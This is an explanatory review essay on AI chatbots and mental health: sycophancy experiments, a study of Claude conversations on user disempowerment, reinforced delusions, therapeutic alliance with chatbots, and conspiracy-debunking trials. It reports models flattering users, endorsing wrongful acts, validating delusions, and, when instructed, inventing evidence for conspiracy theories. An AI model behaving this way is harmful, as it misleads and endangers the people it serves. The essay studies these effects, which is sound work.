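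After five days, people with the memory model or the unpersonalised model said they felt less comfortable asking other people for advice, but people whose model had the questionnaire profile did not. If assistants reduce the appeal of friends and experts as advisers, that would be a serious harm, but every group talked to an AI, so the study cannot show how comfort would have changed without one. Its published results also cover attitudes and behaviour towards advisers rather than symptoms, so they can't show whether people deteriorate over longer use, a question the UK trial left unanswered.

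### Experiments with assistants that agree

An assistant designed to avoid changing anyone's mind might agree with whatever the user believes. Existing models often do something like this. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a post from someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised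 the writer's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins. Reddit users' moral judgments aren't definitive, but judgments from paid online workers gave similar results.

Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of such replies in experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. People with the agreeable model rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in experiments with imaginary conflicts. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of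 those who had received agreeable ones.

The reply's tone, whether warmer or more neutral, made no significant difference to these judgments, and neither did telling people that it came from an AI rather than a human. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much, so labelling replies as AI is unlikely to protect people from flattery.

But these experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so they can't show whether agreement made people more stubborn or criticism made them doubt themselves. Some of the participants who discussed real conflicts may also have been in the right, in which case the disapproving model misled them. The researchers had considered adding a neutral reply, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

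*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later set of studies, did include a neutral model. The researchers generated its replies with GPT-4o, then ran them through GPT-4o again to remove any validating language. In one experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic model did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but it suggests that much of the effect they found may have come from the disapproving replies.

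The longest of these studies randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those assigned a model had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, mostly about questionable choices such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic model became almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral model, but spent no less time with others. The type of model made no difference to participants' emotional well-being.

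These effects are small. The group with no AI did not fill in the weekly surveys that measured satisfaction, so the sycophantic model may have made friends seem less satisfying, or the neutral one may have made them seem more satisfying. If the sycophantic model was responsible, it is probably because it made people feel understood without the effort that friends require. In another of the studies, after a single conversation with the sycophantic model, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem.

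Users also contribute to the agreement they get by pushing back. In the personal-guidance conversations that Anthropic analysed, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. A person who keeps insisting that their colleagues are hostile may eventually get a model to agree, then treat its answer as an independent opinion.

### What 1.5 million Claude conversations can show

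Experiments can show that agreement influences people, but not how often it goes badly wrong in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the team used Claude models to classify the conversations without people reading them. They searched for three ways in which an assistant might disempower a user:

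| Type of distortion | What could go wrong | Example of a severe case | Conversations with signs that it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The user comes to believe something false | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user adopts Claude's moral judgments in place of their own | The user says they trust only Claude's ethical guidance | None found |
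| Action | The user acts against their own values | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for each type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076%. Moderate or severe potential for at least one type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

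These figures mostly measure the potential for harm rather than how often harm occurs. Suppose a user asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship and sends it unchanged. The classifier might reasonably flag the conversation because the user let Claude make a personal decision about what to say, but the message may express exactly what the user meant. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor's authority, which could distort a patient's choices but usually doesn't.

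The last column comes closer to measuring actual harm because it counts conversations in which users, for example, acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. Some told Claude that the message "wasn't me". These rates probably miss most such cases, since people rarely return to a chat to report that its advice turned out badly. They may also include people who would have done the same thing without Claude. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the harm Claude caused.

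The classifier is also imprecise. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. The study is most useful for describing how these conversations go. When Claude distorted someone's view of reality, it usually confirmed a belief the user already held, particularly about what another person was thinking, and the user then built on that confirmation. Claude seldom invented a falsehood.

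Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion if its rate matched Claude's.

### Chatbot-reinforced delusions

The most serious worry about agreement is that a chatbot could strengthen a delusion. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot, which training has made agreeable, treats it as plausible. The user becomes more confident and says so. Since chatbots adapt to what has already been said in a conversation, the next reply goes further. The title refers to a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

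People with psychosis may be especially vulnerable because they tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence. Many are also isolated, so they have fewer friends who might challenge a false belief, such as that the neighbours are spying on them.

Good evidence supports parts of this account. The experiments above show that models agree too readily, and the Claude study found conversations in which Claude repeatedly told users that they were right about being under surveillance or having a divine mission. Researchers can therefore be fairly sure that assistants sometimes validate delusional beliefs. They know much less about whether this causes illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or makes an existing illness worse.

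Dohnány and colleagues tested the feedback loop in 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in either one increased paranoia in the other. However, the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and a language model playing a paranoid person may be much easier or much harder to sway than a real one.

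The evidence about people is mostly individual cases. Two of the paper's authors have seen patients in UK clinics with emerging psychosis or mania whose chatbot use seemed to follow this pattern. Newspapers have reported many more. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 alleged cases of psychiatric harm. The reviewers could code severity in 61 reports, of which 57% concerned a death by suicide and 20% a psychiatric hospital admission. Since there were only 36 cases, these percentages must count articles, so a widely covered case counts several times. Chat logs were the main evidence in just over half of the reports, and only one report cited police or medical records.

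Journalists also write about a death far more often than about someone who talked to a chatbot and felt a bit better, so the review can't show how common any outcome is. A case report also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. If one in 5,000 people developed a psychotic illness each year, a billion users would include 200,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of those people would be using a chatbot as they became ill, and some would talk to it about their delusions.

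Case reports still matter, because doctors often notice a rare harm before anyone can measure it. A chat log in which an assistant encourages someone's delusion is reason enough to fix the assistant, even if the assistant's role in the illness is uncertain. But we can't estimate from these reports how many people chatbots make psychotic. The trials found small average effects, which don't rule out severe harm to a few people.

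### Why approval is a poor guide

Companies can't run a three-week trial every time they change a model, but when OpenAI relied on what users liked in April 2025, the results were bad. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward when training an update to GPT-4o. The company thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

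The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and gave more weight to the users' response. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI has openly described how the replies changed, but its account includes no measure of their effect on users.

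The Claude study found the same problem in users' ratings. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, even when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted on Claude's guidance or moral judgments and showed signs of harm, often including regret, got lower ratings. Ratings can therefore reflect harm that users have noticed, but users may still rate a conversation highly if they haven't noticed that it harmed them.

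People also choose models that agree with them when they have alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those participants tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. If users could choose a model's personality, many would probably end up with one that agrees with them.

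The less popular reply is not necessarily the better one. An assistant that wrongly tells someone they caused a quarrel will also get poor ratings, and deserves them. An assistant can't avoid choosing between agreement and disagreement by staying neutral, because people may take a neutral answer as approval. Both agreeing with someone and trying to change their mind can influence them, for better or worse.

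Measuring people's mood right after a conversation has a similar weakness. In the UK trial, people felt better after discussing hobbies than after discussing a problem, but the difference was gone within three weeks. A company that judged its assistant by users' mood after each chat would learn to steer people away from their problems. The person dreading dinner with their colleagues might give a higher rating to an assistant that called the colleagues awful than to one that suggested testing the belief. The company still wouldn't know which reply would leave them better off a month later.

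## What the bond with a therapist or a chatbot contributes

Clients who trust their therapist and agree with them about what they are doing together tend to improve more than clients who don't. The link is modest, and part of it arises because people who are getting better think more highly of their therapist. People report similar bonds with some chatbots. But in a large experiment, making a chatbot warmer increased users' attachment to it without making them feel any better after a month.

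### Bond, goals and tasks

Psychotherapists call this working relationship the alliance. In the 1970s, the psychologist Edward Bordin divided it into three parts: a bond between client and therapist, agreement on the goals of therapy, and agreement on the tasks that should achieve them. The person who dreads dinner with their colleagues might like their therapist and agree with them on the goal, but see no point in writing down predictions about how a colleague will answer a question, so they probably won't do it.

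A trusting client can still have a weak alliance. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) reproduces part of the fifth session of a CBT course for anxiety. The client calls the therapist the expert, expects to be told what to do, and thinks the thought diary they had planned is silly. The therapist welcomes the trust but insists that they need a shared understanding of the problem. The client then admits fearing where an honest look at an old, wilder self might lead. A therapist who had simply accepted the client's deference would have missed this fear.

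Researchers usually measure the alliance with a questionnaire, most often a version of the Working Alliance Inventory. The short version has 12 statements, four for each part of the alliance, along the lines of "We agree on what is important for me to work on". Clients rate how often each one is true, from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always), and researchers average the answers. The studies that Flückiger and colleagues collected used 39 different measures of the alliance, and even the best-established ones share less than half of their variance.

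Their meta-analysis covers 295 groups of clients (about 30,000 people) from studies published between 1978 and 2017. The average correlation between the alliance and the outcome of therapy was 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Only 2% of the correlations were negative, and the average was almost the same (0.275) in 23 studies of therapy over the internet. Four earlier meta-analyses found correlations between 0.21 and 0.28, so the figure is unlikely to change much.

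About 8% of the variation in clients' outcomes goes along with variation in alliance (the square of the correlation, 0.278² = 0.077). The other 92% goes with other things, such as how ill the client was, what happened in their life, and errors in the questionnaires. If alliance and outcome both follow bell curves, about 59% of clients with an above-average alliance do better than average, compared with 41% of those with a below-average one. This difference is real across many clients but far too small to predict how a particular client will fare.

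The link between the bond and outcomes may be weaker in some treatments. *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* pools five studies and finds a correlation of about 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in outcomes. Much of that treatment involves facing feared situations without performing rituals, so its success may depend more on whether clients do the exercises than on how they feel about the therapist.

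### Which comes first

A client who is sleeping properly again after six sessions has good reason to think well of the therapist, so a rating of the alliance at that point partly reflects improvement that has already happened. Early ratings are less affected by this, and they explain about 5% of the variation in outcomes, according to *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020).

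That paper tries to separate the two directions by following clients from session to session. It reanalysed 17 datasets from nine countries, covering the first seven sessions of 5,350 clients. Clients usually rated their symptoms at the start of a session and the alliance at the end, so the researchers could test both directions. Clients who rated the alliance higher than usual after one session tended to have fewer symptoms than usual at the start of the next. Those who arrived with fewer symptoms than usual also tended to rate that session's alliance higher. This pattern can produce an upward spiral, and presumably a downward one too.

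Comparing each client with themselves over time rules out explanations based on stable traits. Friendly people may get on well with therapists and also recover faster, but a client is about as friendly in session three as in session four. It can't rule out explanations based on things that change from week to week. A client who makes up with their sister on Tuesday may be warmer to the therapist on Wednesday and still feel better a week later, whatever the therapist did.

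Researchers can also adjust for how clients were when they started therapy. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) did this by combining 60 samples with 6,061 people. *Psychotherapy Works* (Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues, 2024) reports that the adjustment reduced the correlation between alliance and outcome only from 0.25 to 0.22. So clients' starting characteristics, at least those researchers measured, explain little of the correlation.

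Early improvement doesn't seem to explain all of the link between alliance and improvement either. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* describes a study of an internet programme in which alliance ratings after three weeks still predicted improvement when the researchers accounted for early changes in symptoms. Other studies in the same review had mixed results.

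Some questionnaires about the bond between patient and therapist may partly measure whether symptoms have improved, which would make a correlation between their scores and improvement almost certain. *Therapeutic alliance, motivation for change, and mental distress as psychological correlates*, a study of people treated by webcam for excessive internet use, raises this possibility about the alliance questionnaire it used.

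Therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results, according to Flückiger and colleagues. It is hard to explain that pattern by one client having a good week, although some therapists may have easier clients. The alliance probably helps people improve, but by less than the 8% figure suggests. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a stronger or weaker relationship. They can do this with a chatbot, but they can hardly ask therapists to be cold to half their clients.

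### Ruptures and their repair

A rupture is a strain or breakdown in the alliance. A client may show it openly, by saying the exercises are useless or accusing the therapist of not listening, or quietly, by changing the subject, canceling sessions or agreeing to homework they don't intend to do. To repair a rupture, the therapist has to notice it, ask about it without getting defensive, and acknowledge any part they played. They can then explain the task better or change it. In *Psychotherapy Works*, Flückiger and colleagues say interruptions to the alliance are not uncommon and advise therapists to explore them without treating them as catastrophes.

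Suppose a therapist asks the client who believes their colleagues are hostile what else could explain a curt email, and the client replies, "You're on their side." Dropping the question would ease the tension but leave the belief unchanged, while pressing on might drive the client away. To repair the bond, the therapist might first admit that the question sounded dismissive and ask how the email felt to read, then return to other explanations when the client is willing. The client would also learn that a relationship can survive a disagreement, which might help with the colleagues.

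An unrepaired rupture may end the therapy, and dislike of the professional was a common reason for stopping early in the Australian survey. But the alliance does not predict dropout very consistently. Among the newer studies in the 2018 meta-analysis by Flückiger and colleagues, five that looked only at dropout found correlations of 0, 0.06, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.48 between a better alliance and staying in therapy. *The impact of working alliance in managing youth anxiety and depression* describes a study in which people with a stronger early alliance were more likely to complete individual therapy, but not group therapy. Clients who stay in therapy do not necessarily improve, since a stronger alliance in that study was not associated with better results for depression or anxiety, even in individual therapy.

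The meta-analysis gives no deterioration rates, but they can be roughly estimated by assuming that 5% of clients deteriorate, as in the trials for depression, and that outcomes follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.278, about 2% of clients whose alliance is one standard deviation above average would deteriorate, compared with about 8% of those one standard deviation below. A poor alliance may therefore be a useful warning sign, even though alliance explains little of the overall variation in outcomes. It would be useful whether the poor relationship was making the client worse or the client's decline was damaging the relationship.

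### Alliance scores for chatbots

Chatbot companies have asked their users the same questions. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 36,070 people who had signed up for Woebot, which was rule-based at the time. Their scores averaged 3.36 out of 5 for the alliance as a whole and 3.8 for the bond, close to the bond scores in earlier studies of CBT, which were 4.0 for individual therapy and 3.8 for group therapy. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) found slightly higher scores among 1,205 Wysa users with signs of anxiety or depression, at 3.64 overall and 3.98 for the bond. In the Therabot trial the overall score was 3.59, which Heinz and colleagues consider similar to outpatient therapy.

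These comparisons are between chatbot users and clients in other studies, who may have been very different people. The Woebot and Wysa users also answered within five days of starting, so their scores may reflect a good first impression more than any work done with the chatbot. Anyone who disliked the app on the first day had probably already stopped using it. Woebot's maker ran the Woebot study, and some of the Wysa researchers worked for Wysa.

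The scores for goals and tasks are lower than the bond scores. MobiHealthNews' *Mental health chatbot does best when acknowledging it's not human* reports that Woebot scored 3.25 for goals and 2.99 for tasks, so users liked it more than they agreed with what it had them do. Therabot's overall scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.27, compared with about 0.8 for the other two. On a 5-point scale, that spread means some users must have scored it below 2.5.

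Most chatbot trials don't measure the therapeutic alliance, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. In one that did, people reported a stronger alliance with a chatbot called XiaoE than a comparison group did with an e-book. If people can rate their alliance with an e-book, a score alone doesn't establish that a relationship exists.

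More accurate replies don't seem to strengthen the bond much either, since the two versions of Woebot that Campellone and colleagues compared had similar bond scores.

### The path model from the Kai trial

In the Kai trial, Shoshani and colleagues used a path model to relate students' alliance with Kai to their use of it and their symptoms. In a path model, researchers decide which measurements influence which others, then estimate how strong each influence would be. Each additional standard deviation of alliance was associated with 0.31 standard deviations more use (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.43) and 0.58 standard deviations more improvement in symptoms (0.46 to 0.69). Shoshani told HCPLive that alliance predicted engagement, which in turn predicted improvement.

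The model can't show that the alliance caused any of this, because the researchers did not randomly assign students to a strong or weak alliance with Kai. Researchers choose the direction of the arrows in a path model, and the data often fit equally well with an arrow reversed. With just two standardised measurements, for example, the coefficient is their correlation, which is the same in either direction. A student who had been less anxious for a month might well feel that Kai understood them. Students who started out hopeful may also have liked the chatbot more and recovered sooner anyway.

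The size of the coefficient is another reason for caution. If 0.58 were a simple correlation, the alliance with Kai would explain about a third of the variation in improvement, more than four times as much as the alliance with a human therapist does. A bond with an app is unlikely to matter so much more. Students' general satisfaction probably influenced their answers to both sets of questions.

Kai did better than group therapy on anxiety. Students rated Kai and the human therapists about equally for warmth and competence, so warmth doesn't explain the difference. Kai's constant availability is a more likely reason.

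### An experiment with a warmer chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that is very difficult to run with therapists. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults, who matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity, to one of five versions of an AI model whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% finished.

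All five versions used the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers adjusted its warmth with a steering vector. A language model represents the conversation as long lists of numbers when it composes a reply, and a steering vector is a change to those numbers that pushes the model towards a particular kind of reply. The researchers found theirs using about 16,000 examples that paired a friendly, personal reply with a reserved one. Adding the whole vector made the model joke, express emotions, claim experiences of its own and take an interest in the user's life. Adding half made it moderately warm, adding none left it unchanged, and subtracting half or all of it made it increasingly distant. Written instructions can have a similar effect, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. The steered model barely changed its manner when simulated users asked it to.

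The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK politics, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

| What participants reported | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
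| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Reliance, such as acting on its advice | +2.7 points |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
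| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

People got used to the warmth. In the first session the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. People liked the moderately warm version best and became most attached to it. Commercial models are not far from that level of warmth. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models and found that the typical one released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama with just over a quarter of the vector added.

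Over the month, people became sadder about ending their conversations, especially in the final week, while feeling less understood. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimate that one more person shows it for every 23 who get a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one. They call the pattern "dependency", which seems too strong, because they identify it by whether people's ratings drifted up or down over four weeks, and it's normal to be a bit sad when a daily routine ends. They also tested for a difference in only one direction, which makes a significant result easier to get.

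The lack of benefit is more convincing. Warm versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month, and emotional health was no better at the end. If the link between alliance and outcome in psychotherapy were entirely causal, strengthening the alliance by one standard deviation would improve the outcome by about 0.28 standard deviations. If ratings of feeling understood had a standard deviation of 25 points, the warm versions raised them by about 0.4 standard deviations. At that rate, emotional health should have improved by about 0.11 standard deviations, twice the largest benefit within the trial's confidence interval.

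Warmth alone seems to do little for people's mental health, but the alliance may still matter in therapy. The participants were members of the public who had not come for treatment, and they had no agreed goals or exercises. A bond may help mainly by making people more willing to do difficult things, such as testing a belief about their colleagues. The steering also made the model more sycophantic, so harm from too much agreement could have cancelled out a benefit from warmth.

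Talking about feelings every day did not help either. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, the emotional group fared about the same and the politics group fared better, so the emotional conversations may have taken up time without doing damage. This conclusion is tentative because the single-conversation group came from a separate study, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants between the two studies.

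### A year with Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer, but without an experiment. For *Living with AI Companions*, they surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to AI characters such as fictional heroes, romantic partners and mentors. They surveyed 439 of these users again about 12 months later.

People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and by then they also used them more for companionship and disclosed more about themselves. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship as some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Heavier use at the second survey was associated with lower well-being, even after the researchers controlled for well-being a year earlier. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which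 accounted for part of this association. The effects were small. For each standard deviation of heavier use, the estimated loss of well-being through less time with other people was about 0.02 standard deviations.

The second survey reached only 37% of the original participants, mostly because the others had left the website where the researchers had recruited them. Intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't measured. The missing users could include both people whose lives had become much worse and people who were too busy with friends to answer surveys.

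It is also unclear what caused what, because the researchers asked about current chatbot use, time with other people and current well-being in the same survey. The answers would look the same whether chatbots drew people away from their friends and made them less happy, or people became depressed, stopped seeing friends and turned to a chatbot for company. Chatbot use at the start of the year did not predict well-being at the end once the researchers had accounted for later use.

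### Whether a chatbot bond is an alliance

In psychotherapy, researchers usually measure the alliance by asking clients, and the answers predict improvement even though nobody checks what the therapist feels. If a chatbot user feels understood, shares the aim of the exercises and thinks they make sense, it isn't obvious what the alliance lacks. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, 830 people could rarely tell ChatGPT's replies to couple-therapy scenarios from those of 13 therapists, and generally rated ChatGPT's higher on key principles of therapy. But the participants were judging written replies to someone else's problem, which is very different from having a relationship with the writer.

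*Your robot therapist is not your therapist* argues that a chatbot cannot form a genuine therapeutic relationship and can offer at most a "digital" alliance that exists in the user's perception. Bordin's definition supports this to some extent, because agreement on goals means little if one side would have agreed to anything. A sycophantic assistant that accepts every goal might get the same top score on the questionnaire for agreeing on what is important to work on as a therapist who spent an hour negotiating it.

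Users may also supply much of the bond themselves. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already used AI companions talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their impressions of it moved closer to their impressions of their own companions. If people carry a relationship over from one chatbot to another, a high alliance score may depend as much on the user as on the product.

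Therapists normally work towards a point where the client no longer needs them. An assistant has no last session unless someone designs one, and a company that charges by the month loses income when a user recovers and leaves. Assistants may also handle ruptures in the bond badly. If a user complaining about colleagues types "You're on their side", an assistant that has learned to please may apologise and agree that the colleagues sound awful, which preserves the bond but abandons the task. If the user closes the app, the assistant may never respond to the rupture, whereas a therapist would notice that the client had missed a session.

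Developers could avoid these failings by building an assistant that disagrees politely, asks regularly whether the work is helping, and agrees with the user at the start when to stop. Human therapists miss ruptures too, and some keep clients for too long. Shoshani told HCPLive that Kai is a "transitional bridge" back to human relationships and clinicians, not a therapist. There is good evidence that people can feel a bond with a chatbot, but much less that chatbots can negotiate goals and tasks or repair a rupture. Since making a chatbot warmer did not improve users' average well-being, these abilities may matter more than the bond.

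## Chatbots that argue people out of false beliefs

A chatbot doesn't seem to need much of a bond with someone to change their beliefs. In several experiments since 2024, conversations of about ten minutes have made people less sure of conspiracy theories, and in the best-known experiment the effect lasted at least two months. Similar conversations can make people more sure of false theories. Researchers have measured only some of the ways either kind of conversation might leave people worse off.

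### The original experiments

A conspiracy theory explains events as the work of powerful people plotting in secret. Psychologists have often argued that these beliefs meet a need, such as feeling in control, so evidence hardly affects them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that the evidence used in earlier attempts to change these beliefs was too general. Two people may believe the same theory for quite different reasons, and a standard fact sheet might address neither person's.

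The researchers recruited American adults online and asked them to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence. Participants then rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers dropped anyone who rated it below 50 or had not named a real conspiracy theory.

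The researchers randomly assigned 60% of the rest to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. They gave the model each participant's theory, reasons and rating, and instructed it to persuade the participant that the theory was unsupported. The participant's explanation was the opening message, so the model could respond to their evidence from its first reply. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The other 40%, the control group, had a similar conversation about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Participants in both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

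In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 21% among people who discussed it and 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the 100-point scale. In the second, it fell by 19% and 3%, a difference of 12.3 points. Most people became less sure but did not come to think their theory was more likely false than true. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory came to think this, compared with 2% of the control group.

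When the researchers recontacted people from the first experiment after ten days and two months, belief had not significantly rebounded. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the average effect would still have been 12.7 points. People who considered their theory extremely important to their worldview moved less, by about 6 points.

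A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from a sample of the model's conversations and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. This is a good result, but the sample is small. If the claims were independent, zero false claims out of 128 would be compatible with a false-claim rate of up to about 2%, which could mean many false claims across thousands of long conversations.

In June 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which warned that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public dataset. In September Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 complete cases instead of the 2,190 participants in the original paper. Belief still fell by about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots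 help debunk conspiracy theories* also reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding looks sound, although the original analysis was careless in places.

### Evidence or rapport

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments on why these conversations work. The experiments varied the model's instructions and what participants believed about the model. Relevant facts mattered most, and they still worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

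Their own experiments tested a harder case, in which few facts were available. They recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and 1,042 with such views about the September 2025 assassination of the political activist Charlie Kirk. Within 11 days of each event, participants discussed their theory with a language model, read a list of the known facts, or talked to the model about something else. In both experiments, discussing the theory lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated chat, roughly half the effect found in the earlier 2024 study. The list of facts lowered it by about 1 point.

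So a few facts on a page have little effect, but this doesn't show that the conversation's effect came from rapport. The conversation also addressed each person's own reasons and let them object. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model used fewer factual arguments than it did against older theories. It more often recommended caution while so much was unknown, and asked questions such as what evidence would support or challenge the person's suspicions. These approaches evidently have some effect of their own.

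*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of chatbot conversation with Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. One was tailored to the information behind a person's belief and the other to their values. Both worked better than just telling people the claim was wrong, with no significant difference between them. But the chatbot checked people's claims against the facts in both, so the experiments can't show that an appeal to values works without evidence. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a study supported by the Anti-Defamation League, found that fact-based conversations reduced belief in those theories and made people feel more favourably towards Jews.

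It is less clear whether arguing someone out of one theory protects them from the next. When another gunman threatened Trump two months later, people who had discussed the first attack had about half the odds of believing that the truth would be hidden from most people. But in the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later.

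### The same method in reverse

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued either against the theory or for it.

One participant was 49% sure that the government controls people's behaviour with "chemtrails", chemicals that aircraft supposedly spray in secret. GPT-4o, instructed to argue for the theory, endorsed it and invented evidence. The participant first remarked that the spraying seemed to affect more than behaviour, was soon saying that "we need to stand up to people in power", and finished the conversation 99% sure. The researchers then told the participant that the model had misled them. In a second conversation, GPT-4o rebutted its false claims and explained that the trails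 are ordinary condensation from aircraft, and the participant finished 10% sure.

In both conversations, the model started from what the person already suspected and added specific claims that they could not easily check on the spot. The person then built on those claims. This was an extreme case, since the average rise with the same model was about 12 points.

| Model and instructions | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for the theory | False claims when it argued for the theory |
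|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.6 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

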